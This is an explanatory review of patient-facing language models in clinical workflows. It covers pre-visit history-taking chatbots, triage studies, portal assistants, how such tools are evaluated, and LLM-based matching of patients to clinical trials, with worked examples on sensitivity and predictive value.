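# Patient-facing language models in clinical workflows: matching, pre-visit counselling and the evidence

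## Where language models work with patients in a clinic

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text or speech. Hospitals and clinics have begun to use LLMs to interact directly with patients. A patient may use one to book an appointment, describe symptoms before a visit, or ask what a test result means, and may answer a check-up call from one at home. Other models, such as those that search medical records for people who could join a clinical trial, do not interact with patients.

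Before LLMs, the British company Babylon Health ran a symptom checker that questioned patients and suggested a next step. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), evaluations found that its diagnostic accuracy varied, particularly in specialist care. With an LLM, patients can describe the problem in their own words, and the next question can depend on what they wrote.

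Some products combine an LLM with an older statistical method. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a tool that advises patients where to seek care. Some of the researchers work for Infermedica, which sells such tools. One version gave patients a structured questionnaire and the other talked with them through an LLM, but both used the same statistical engine for the medical reasoning. Patients therefore cannot tell from a chat window on a clinic's website what kind of program produces the advice.

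### One patient's path through care

Joan Pryce, an invented patient, is 61, has type 2 diabetes, and has been short of breath on the stairs for three weeks.

The patient first contacts reception by typing what is wrong into a chat window in the clinic's app, a kind of entry point the industry calls a "digital front door". The program records her reason for coming, checks for signs of an emergency and offers her an appointment. If she had mentioned crushing chest pain, the program should have escalated her case, which means passing it to a human because it is urgent, uncertain or outside the model's task.

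Next, a person or a program has to decide where Joan should go. Her breathlessness might need a heart clinic or a lung clinic, or her family doctor might deal with it alone. In many Western countries the family doctor makes that choice, but in China many patients go straight to a large hospital and pick the department themselves, so a model that suggests one may be doing a job that nobody did before. Around the same time, though Joan doesn't know it yet, another program at the hospital compares her record with the eligibility criteria of a heart-failure trial, which are the written conditions a person must or must not meet to join.

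Two days before an appointment, a chatbot asks a patient when her breathlessness began, what makes it worse and which medicines she takes. This step, called the pre-consultation, produces a referral report, a structured summary that the doctor reads before seeing her. One practical reason to collect the history early is the persistent gap between what patients report and what physicians write down. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites this gap, which often comes from lack of time, selective note-taking and differences in communication style.

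The chatbot can also prepare Joan herself, by explaining that the doctor may order a heart ultrasound and helping her decide which questions to raise first. Clinics have long handed out question lists for this purpose, but *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* points out that most are paper sheets that take no account of the patient's own condition. This kind of counselling support helps patients understand their options and prepare for a decision, which they still make with the doctor.

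After the visit, Joan's blood results appear in the patient portal, a secure website where she can see parts of her record and write to the clinic. US rules require health systems to release results in near real time, so patients often see them before a clinician has explained them. If Joan has a question, she may ask an assistant inside the portal or write to her doctor, for whom a model drafts the answer. A primary care doctor in the Netherlands, interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, described getting a tool's response to an electronic request, putting it into friendlier language and sending it.

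Aftercare is the last stage. Joan goes home with a prescription for a new tablet and a page of instructions that a model has rewritten in plain language. A week later she gets an automated call to check whether she has collected the medicine and whether her ankles are swollen. If she reports swelling, someone has to respond.

*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues, 2026) lays out a similar sequence for emergency care and attaches a human check to each step. A licensed triage nurse still decides how urgent a case is. A clinician signs off all discharge text before the patient sees it. For every follow-up message, the framework specifies which kind of staff member, such as a pharmacist or nurse coordinator, must act on the reply. These are recommendations from emergency physicians and informatics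 specialists, and no trial has tested the scheme as a whole.

### What the systems consist of

During training, an LLM repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* describes the result as language production grounded in statistical regularities. This helps explain both why LLMs are fluent and why they characteristically hallucinate, which means making statements that are false or unsupported by their sources. These statements usually read as smoothly as correct ones.

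Developers have several ways to fit a general model to a clinic's task. The cheapest is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that the patient normally does not see. A prompt can turn one model into quite different tools. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, built three chatbots on the same Google model and changed only the system prompt. One prompt told the model to answer health questions, keep to health topics and refrain from diagnosis or treatment advice. The other two set out a sequence of steps:

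- gather the context of the visit;
- explain what is likely to happen there;
- answer general health questions;
- suggest topics to raise;
- keep a running summary.

One of these two gave answers of ordinary length and the other gave shorter ones.

A prompt can also carry safety rules, but the model may not always follow them. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that explains test results. Its prompt told the model to write at a US sixth-grade reading level (about age eleven or twelve) and to "never invent or assume results not present in the data". The research team made some initial accuracy checks, but nobody logged the assistant's answers during the study or systematically reviewed them for errors, so the study cannot show how often the model followed the rule against inventing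 or assuming results.

In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on a smaller set of specialised texts, such as clinical guidelines or recorded consultations, which changes some or all of its parameters. A fine-tuned model can answer more reliably in its field, but *Large language models in clinical nutrition* warns that a model trained on a small data set can overfit, meaning that it reproduces the peculiarities of its examples and does worse on new cases. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, point out that real conversations from overstretched hospitals contain those hospitals' shortcuts and biases, and that a model trained on them may spread these further.

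Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its parameters. When a question arrives, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection of documents and adds them to the text that the model receives. If Joan asks whether she may eat before her scan, the search can fetch the hospital's current fasting instructions, which would not have been in the model's training data. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* notes that the system can also display the passages behind an answer so that a reader can check them. Retrieval still fails when the search fetches the wrong document or the document is out of date.

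For many clinical tasks, the most important source is the electronic health record, the digital version of the patient's chart. It holds diagnoses, test results, medicines and doctors' notes collected over years. Ordinary software handles fixed fields well, such as a date of birth or a potassium level, but much of the rest is free text. LLMs can add the most with notes such as Joan "stopped the water tablets herself, felt dizzy", which a nurse can easily understand but which is hard to find with a conventional database query.

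### Tools for patients and tools for clinicians

Doctors mostly use AI away from the patient. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Over 80% used AI in their work, mostly for documentation and summaries, and that share was about double the 2023 figure. These tools are clinician-facing, meaning a professional sees the output first and decides what to do with it.

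A patient-facing tool is one that the patient uses directly, or one that produces text or a decision that reaches the patient. Rehman and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers only tools that interact with patients. The wider definition includes the drafted reply to Joan's message. Her doctor reads the draft, but the model wrote most of the words, and a doctor with forty messages to answer may approve them after a glance. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it automation bias. A pre-consultation chatbot is both patient-facing and doctor-facing, since the patient talks to it and the doctor reads its report. In some countries, this distinction affects whether software is legally a medical device.

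Patients also use language models they choose themselves, such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI began to release in January 2026. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, by Xie, Liu and Liu, distinguishes these from systems that a health system controls. A consumer product may have access to parts of the user's medical record if the user connects them. But clinic staff do not supervise it, and they usually learn of its advice only when the patient mentions it.

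A clinic that introduces a chatbot will often be giving it to people who have already consulted another one. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, reported by Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (2026), 25% had used an AI tool for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 59% had used it for their own research before seeing a doctor. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 15% of all adults used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor at all. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 25% and 34% does not measure growth.

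### Matching, and how to measure it

Patient matching here means finding which trial, department, clinician or service fits a given patient. US health officials also use the phrase, as in *Patient Identity and Patient Record Matching*, to mean linking one person's records within and across health systems by details such as name, birth date and address.

When a model suggests a department, it usually does so in conversation with the patient. Trial matching tends to start with patient records instead. In a step called prescreening, the program checks the records, often hundreds or thousands of them, against the eligibility criteria. Trial staff then confirm the results before anyone approaches a patient. Wrongly flagging a patient takes up a few minutes of a coordinator's time, but a patient who is wrongly passed over may never learn that the trial existed, so neither the patient nor their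 doctor has any reason to complain.

Three measures keep these errors apart. Suppose that a program prescreens 1,000 invented patients, of whom 50 are in fact eligible.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Program does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible patients that the program flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of ineligible patients that it excludes, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are eligible, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. So a program with respectable sensitivity and specificity can still give the coordinator a list on which about 70% of the patients are ineligible.

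The reason is that eligible patients are rare in this group. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and a proportion *p* of eligible patients, the relation is

positive predictive value = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

If half of the 1,000 patients were eligible, the same program would correctly flag 400 patients and wrongly flag 50, and the positive predictive value would rise to 89%. A value measured in a specialist clinic, where many patients fit the trial, may therefore be far too high for a general hospital. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even more misleading. The program in the table classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a useless program that never flagged anybody would classify 950 correctly.

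The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that looks for emergencies, though a patient can die if it misses a case, while a false alarm only takes up a nurse's time. All of these measures also depend on someone deciding which patients were true cases. This is usually an expert who has read the record, and experts sometimes disagree.

### How researchers test these tools

The weakest of the common designs uses simulated patients. An actor or another LLM plays a patient from a written case, and the researchers check whether the tool asks the right questions or reaches the right conclusion. They know the correct answer in advance and can test the tool on a heart attack without endangering anyone. Simulations also cost little enough to run in large numbers. Tai-Seale and colleagues report that the vendor of their portal assistant later moved to thousands of artificial conversations with invented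 patients of varied age and literacy. An automated grader scored the conversations, and people periodically checked the grader. But simulations cannot show how the tool performs with a real patient who is frightened, leaves out the important symptom or gives up halfway.

In a single-arm study, all participants use the tool. The portal study had this design: 131 adults asked the assistant about their own test results in a test copy of the portal, then filled in a questionnaire. Such a study can show whether people are able to use a tool and whether they like it. Because it has no comparison group, it cannot show whether the tool improved their understanding of their results. The participants were also volunteers, and 82% had a college degree.

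In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool. With enough patients, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them can reasonably be attributed to the tool. Tao and colleagues assigned patients at two hospitals in western China to use a history-taking chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it, which represented usual care. Tan and colleagues also randomized people, but their comparison group used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Their trial therefore tests whether a structured chatbot is better than a plain one. That is a sensible comparison because many patients already consult plain chatbots, but it doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

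Even a randomized trial should name its primary endpoint, the outcome that serves as its main test, before the results are in. If a tool with no effect undergoes twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Some outcomes are also more open to bias than others. Consultation length can be timed, but satisfaction is measured by questionnaire, and patients who have just spent several minutes with a chatbot know which group they are in, which may bias their answers.

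Rare harms are hard to detect. If 700 patients use a tool and none is seriously harmed, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3 divided by 700, or one patient in 233, which could mean one patient every morning in a busy hospital.

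## How these tasks differ from answering medical questions

Developers usually test a medical language model on exam questions first. The most widely used set, MedQA, comes from licensing exams for doctors, and recent models answer nearly all such questions correctly. But responding to a patient's first message can be a very different task from answering an exam question, even when both describe the same illness.

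The table shows this for diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood. The exam question is invented, and the patient's messages come from a script in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

| | Exam question | First contact |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A 24-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has vomited since last night | "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" |
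| Diabetes | In the first line | A "sugar problem", in the third message |
| Missed insulin | Stated as a warning sign | Mentioned in passing: the patient wasn't eating, so skipped the shot |
| Measurements | Blood glucose, ketones and acidity | None, unless the patient has a meter and uses it |
| Task | Pick one of five diagnoses | Decide what to ask, and respond to the patient's plan to go to sleep |

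At first contact, the patient supplies the facts, often with gaps, and the model has to select which questions to put to the patient. Its reply leads to an action, and a clinician may later rely on the information it passes on. Leaving out a question can do as much harm as making a false statement.

### The patient supplies the facts

The writer of an exam question has already selected the facts that matter, but patients often don't know which facts those are. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the effect in a randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios and asked them to act as the patient. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups could each consult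 one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in less than 44.2%. The comparison group did about as well as the chatbot users on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models often chose the wrong level of care even when working alone, so users account for only part of that failure.

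Information was lost in both directions between users and models. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, which suggests that users often had not told the model enough. The larger loss came when many users left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were poor at picking out the right ones.

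Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

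Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, as a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues treat the differing advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first participant how quickly the headache came on.

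Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did with the models. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. The researchers also had an LLM play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real people did, and their scores on this measure were unrelated to the human scores. This mismatch is a serious problem for developers who rely on simulated patients for safety testing.

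All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models may be better at getting patients to supply missing details, but higher exam scores are not evidence of that. The participants were also not ill. Patients can describe their own pain without remembering a script, though they may be frightened or too unwell to type much.

### The model has to choose what to ask

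Doctors fill in missing facts by asking questions. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the finally accepted diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone in 66 cases. Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague complaint and a problem a clinician can work with.

In July 2026 they tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four scripts. The opening complaints were vomiting, stomach pain, chest pain and a sore leg, and the signs of danger emerged over later messages. Each model went through each script once with only the patient's messages and once with an added "entry-to-care" instruction, which set out four steps:

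- ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case is;
- correct any risky plan the patient mentions;
- recommend a suitable level of care, without sending everyone to the emergency department;
- write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions; none did so when the instruction was included. In the leg case, which involved a possible blood clot, all three models at first recommended treatment for a muscle strain. The exception was the chest-pain script, where every model responded to the words "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. The models gave advice too early mainly when the patient's opening message sounded harmless.

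The models wrote a summary for a clinician in 10 of 12 conversations when explicitly instructed to, and in 0 of 12 without the instruction. This mostly shows that they followed the instruction.

The instruction did not reliably get the models to find the decisive fact. With it, only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin. In further conversations, an LLM played the patient and gave clinical facts only when asked, until a scripted message revealed the skipped insulin. Before that message, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. All the models recognised the danger once they learned of the skipped insulin, so they had the medical knowledge but had failed to ask the question that would have let them use it.

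The experiment was small. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once, included no harmless cases and no human doctors for comparison, and did not have independent reviewers score the transcripts blind, so their counts cannot show how often chatbots fail patients. The final advice was usually cautious with or without the instruction.

*SymptomAI* (2026), a much larger study, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. The chatbots that conducted a dedicated symptom interview before suggesting a diagnosis did substantially better than those that let the user lead the conversation. The accuracy figures are less certain because the study relied on participants' own reports of the correct diagnosis, but the participants were real people describing their own symptoms.

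*CARE-Bench* (2026) tests advice on where to seek care. It suggests that when a complaint is vague, targeted questions with brief safety precautions may be better than a long answer that mixes self-care, emergency signs and follow-up questions.

### Scoring an interview

An interview has no single correct answer, so researchers need another way to score it. Li, Tauseef and colleagues developed one at a walk-in clinic near Toronto for *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (2025). While 45 patients with new symptoms waited for a doctor, each answered questions in a chat window. The questions came from a fixed questionnaire, a chatbot running on GPT-4 or a licensed health professional posing as a chatbot. All three used the same 15 questions, but the chatbot and the health professional could reword them and follow up.

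Two researchers then scored each answer on four criteria:

- **Clarity.** "Yes, the pill" is an unclear answer to a question about medicines.
- **Depth.** A bare "yes" to a question about chronic conditions lacks detail.
- **Informativeness.** A patient who gives ear pain as the reason for the visit, and ear pain again as the symptom, has added nothing new.
- **Relevance.** A patient who responds to a request for a discomfort score by bringing up a lump on the back has not answered the question.

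An answer was satisfactory if it met all four criteria, either at once or after a follow-up question.

| | Questionnaire | Chatbot | Hidden human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Satisfactory answers in the end | 79.7% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| Follow-up questions asked | 0 | 9 | 48 |
| Unsatisfactory first answers followed up | None | 8 of 37 | 22 of 41 |

The chatbot was especially poor at detecting unclear answers. It let 19 of 20 pass, while the human let 6 of 15 pass. Much of the chatbot's advantage over the questionnaire came from better wording of the first question. That advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, and only the difference between the human and the questionnaire was clearly significant. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and two thirds of the patients were under 35.

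The scoring method can miss false answers, because an answer can be clear, detailed and relevant without being true, and nobody checked the answers against medical records. It also leaves out how patients felt about the conversation, which they may rate differently from clinicians.

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, automated this kind of assessment. They built simulated patients from the records of 437 adults in a US intensive-care database, linking each patient to symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and test results. The model under test plays the doctor. It asks one question at a time, up to a limit, and then writes a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Another AI model checks the consultation for a list of known failures and deducts points on eight dimensions:

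- questioning skill;
- coverage of the history;
- handling of unclear answers;
- professional conduct;
- clarity of explanation;
- use of the information gathered;
- diagnosis;
- medication safety.

Researchers can see what the model failed to find out because the record contains the facts. A benchmark that supplies the facts in the question cannot measure this. The 12 models questioned patients well, scoring between 4.43 and 4.99 out of 5 for questioning skill, but they missed much of the history, scoring only 2.08 to 3.02 for coverage. They also scored only 2.57 to 3.32 for handling unclear answers.

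Testing only a model's final diagnosis can miss differences that matter to a doctor who wants a complete history before an appointment. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet reached the correct diagnosis at similar rates (61.1% and 62.4% of cases), but GPT-5.5 omitted the patient's past medical history in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for Claude.

The test can also help separate poor questioning from poor reasoning. In 190 cases where every model had gathered enough information, diagnosis scores rose by 0.15 to 0.28 points, while medication scores barely changed. Missing information therefore explains only part of the weak diagnoses. The choice of patients is a limitation, since people in intensive care are far sicker than most people who message a clinic. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

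### The output triggers an action

A wrong exam answer only lowers a score, but if a chatbot wrongly advises a patient to wait, the patient may stay at home with a dangerous illness. The Pew survey found that some adults consult chatbots when deciding whether to see a doctor.

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Undertriage is recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and overtriage is recommending more. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer product in the week of its launch. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. For each of the 960 prompts, the product had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one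 within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to clear emergencies. For cases that patients could safely manage at home, it recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses, usually by one level. It never recommended too little care in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

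The 51.6% comes from only four written cases covering two conditions, diabetic ketoacidosis and an asthma attack. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma response, the product identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of respiratory failure, then played it down. The product seems to have had more trouble with emergencies that depend on how an illness is developing than with those with a well-known set of symptoms.

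In borderline cases, comments from friends or family also raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range that the doctors considered acceptable. The banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal test results.

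OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which it continually updates, according to Pulse Today, a British publication for health professionals. The study's prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow the model to ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the undertriage rate depended heavily on the format.

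| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer that counted as undertriage still advised the patient to see someone the same day. For ketoacidosis, the answers usually advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take readings. The AI graders had to reduce this advice to one of four categories, and placed many of the answers under "24 to 48 hours". Across all the rewritten cases, 60% of free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

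In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. They narrowed that claim after the fuller replication, in which free-text answers to patient-style messages were slightly less accurate overall than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%). Their design also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders scored it, and they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. On the single version of each emergency case that they used, the original data show one error in four, so 25% is a fairer comparison for their results than 51.6%.

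The reply makes it hard to treat 51.6% as a general rate of missed emergencies, but it doesn't show that the conditional advice was safe. Such advice works only if the patient reads to the end, has a glucose meter and acts on the reading, and the people in Bean and colleagues' study often didn't use a correct suggestion. Neither triage study let a patient answer the model's questions, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues themselves say an experiment that does so is the most important one missing.

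Some newer models have undertriaged less often on other written cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the lower rates do not measure improvement in the models.

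### Omissions matter as much as false statements

A multiple-choice exam always includes the correct answer among its options, but a patient using a chatbot has no such list and may not realise that the chatbot has left out the advice they needed.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured omissions using 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Doctors, mostly specialists, rated the harm that could result from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doctors wrote the questions, so these rates do not apply to patients, who would probably provide less information.

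*IatroBench* (2026) scored harmful statements or advice separately from harmful omissions, and all six models tested did worse on omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for statements or advice and 1.13 for omissions. The researchers had ranked it and Anthropic's Opus in advance as the two most safety-trained models, and Opus showed a similar gap. Opus also did the scoring, which is a reason for caution in comparing the models. A developer who counts only hallucinations could make a chatbot look safer by having it say less.

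### A clinician relies on the result

A doctor has to trust that a history taken by PreA (the chatbot in Tao and colleagues' trial) or Google's AMIE is reasonably complete. Suppose Joan Pryce has stopped taking her water tablets, but her referral report does not mention it. Her doctor cannot tell whether she said she was still taking them or the chatbot never asked.

A useful report therefore has to record what remains unknown. A neat summary of the vomiting case that left out diabetes could mislead a nurse more than the patient's own untidy message, because it would look like the result of a proper interview. Hua and colleagues included unknowns in their definition of a good handoff, along with the timeline, the important symptoms that are present or absent, and the reason for any urgency, but they checked only whether a summary existed and did not rate its quality. The walk-in clinic study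 does not show how well chatbots write such reports either, because a medical resident wrote the summaries for the doctors there.

Clinicians can also make too little use of what a model provides. In a study by Wu and colleagues, 101 generalist physicians did better on cases with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But they often left out valuable actions that the model had recommended, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Bean and colleagues' participants, who had no medical training, left out correct suggestions in much the same way. Testing a referral report therefore means checking both its accuracy and what the doctor does after reading it.

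## Matching patients to clinical trials

Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* that fewer than 10% of adults with cancer join a treatment trial. About one trial in five closes early, often because it could not find enough patients. Finding patients is slow when a coordinator has to read each patient's notes. At Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a cancer centre in New York, checking one patient against the full list of trials can take up to 45 minutes.

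Some matching programs start with one patient and search a registry of trials, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Others start with one trial and search a hospital's records for people who might join it, as Joan Pryce's hospital does for its heart-failure study. Both kinds follow much the same steps.

### From the protocol to the phone call

Suppose Joan's trial is open to adults with confirmed heart failure who have taken a steady dose of water tablets for four weeks, have healthy kidneys and have had no heart attack in the past six months. The program first splits this description into single conditions. It then searches the record for relevant passages and labels each condition as met, not met or unknown. The table gives the right labels for an invented record and mistakes a program could easily make.

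| Condition | Joan's record | Right label | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Date of birth | Met | None |
| Confirmed heart failure | "Possible heart failure, ultrasound requested" | Unknown | Treating a suspected illness as confirmed |
| Steady dose of water tablets for four weeks | On the prescription list, but a nurse's note from last week reads "stopped the water tablets herself, felt dizzy" | Not met | Reading only the prescription list |
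| Healthy kidneys | Normal blood test, 14 months old | Unknown | Accepting an out-of-date result |
| No heart attack in the past six months | "Denies heart attack. Father had one in May." | Met | Missing the word "denies", or counting the father's heart attack as hers |

Splitting eligibility criteria into separate conditions is difficult because trial protocols are full of exceptions. If a protocol excludes people with cancer in the past five years "except treated skin cancer", a program that separates the exception from the rule will turn away patients who could have joined. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* describes tools that convert criteria into database queries, and lists hallucination and mapping errors, such as linking a condition to the wrong medical code, among their typical failures. A mistake at this stage can affect every patient because the program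 applies the same faulty condition to all the records. The risk increases with the number of conditions. Early cancer trials often have more than 60, according to Kern (2026) in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*.

The next step is retrieval. Reading a long record in full takes a lot of computation, so many systems cut records into short passages. A program converts each passage and each condition into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then passes the model the passages whose embeddings are closest to the condition's. Some systems add a keyword search, which helps with exact names such as those of genes and drugs. If the search misses the nurse's note about Joan, the model will receive only her prescription list, with nothing to suggest that she isn't taking the tablets.

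A program can label a condition correctly only if the record contains the information. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Model-Based Modeling...*, checked this at the Mayo Clinic for five trials of dementia treatments, which had screened a total of 364 patients. Database queries and text searches found basic details such as age for every patient but cognitive test results and gene tests for none, although dementia trials often use these to select patients. Kern cites earlier studies in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients could not be classified because their data were incomplete or ambiguous.

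Designers have to decide how the program handles an eligibility condition when the patient's record doesn't show whether it is met. If the program counts the condition as met, coordinators get a long list that includes many unsuitable patients. If it counts the condition as not met, it silently excludes people with incomplete records. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* points out that patients from underrepresented groups often have more fragmented records, with care spread over several health systems. Counting unknown conditions as not met would therefore probably exclude these patients more often than others.

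Kern's system, TrialTriage, uses an LLM to pull seven values from the patient's notes, such as age, diagnosis and liver tests, and fixed rules to decide whether the patient qualifies. If a value is missing, the system emails the trial's lead investigator, reads the reply and applies the rules again. After 48 hours without an answer, it hands the case to staff. TrialTriage classified all 90 test cases correctly, but LLMs had written those cases from the same seven criteria that the rules contain. Kern tested the email step on only six cases and played the investigator himself. The system resolved four, and the other two stayed ambiguous because he replied that he did not have the information.

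Even fixed rules can fail because of differences in wording. TrialTriage's rules initially matched "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", a term doctors commonly use for the same disease. Their results differed from the answer key on more than half of one set of cases until Kern corrected the rules.

Dates cause trouble because many criteria depend on the order of events. In *Translating evidence into practice*, Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in San Antonio that scores each clinic visit separately and then adds up the results for the patient. It does not yet capture how visits relate in time, so it could struggle with a criterion such as "steady dose for four weeks". Negation is a problem in the criteria as well as in the notes. A patient who meets an exclusion criterion, such as "heart attack in the past six months", is ineligible, so a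 model that confuses exclusion with inclusion criteria will reverse the answer. The San Antonio system also flagged a patient whose heart condition had recently worsened, although the protocol excluded such patients for their safety.

The program then has to combine its labels into one decision, and small errors add up. If a model labels each criterion correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* criteria right is *a*ⁿ. TrialGPT, a 2024 system, labelled 87.3% of single criteria correctly. By this formula, it would get all the criteria right for a trial with ten of them about 26% of the time (0.873¹⁰), while a model with 98% accuracy would do so about 82% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult records and a wrong label on one criterion often leaves the final decision unchanged. They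 do help explain why a system can score well on single criteria but produce a much less accurate list of patients.

Many systems use a total score instead of requiring patients to meet every condition. The San Antonio system flags patients who score at least 2 on a scale that runs from below zero to about 3. With a score, a patient who otherwise fits well can still pass despite one doubtful condition, but several minor matches can also outweigh an exclusion that should have ruled the patient out. The score also ranks patients for a trial, or trials for a patient, so staff can start with the most promising.

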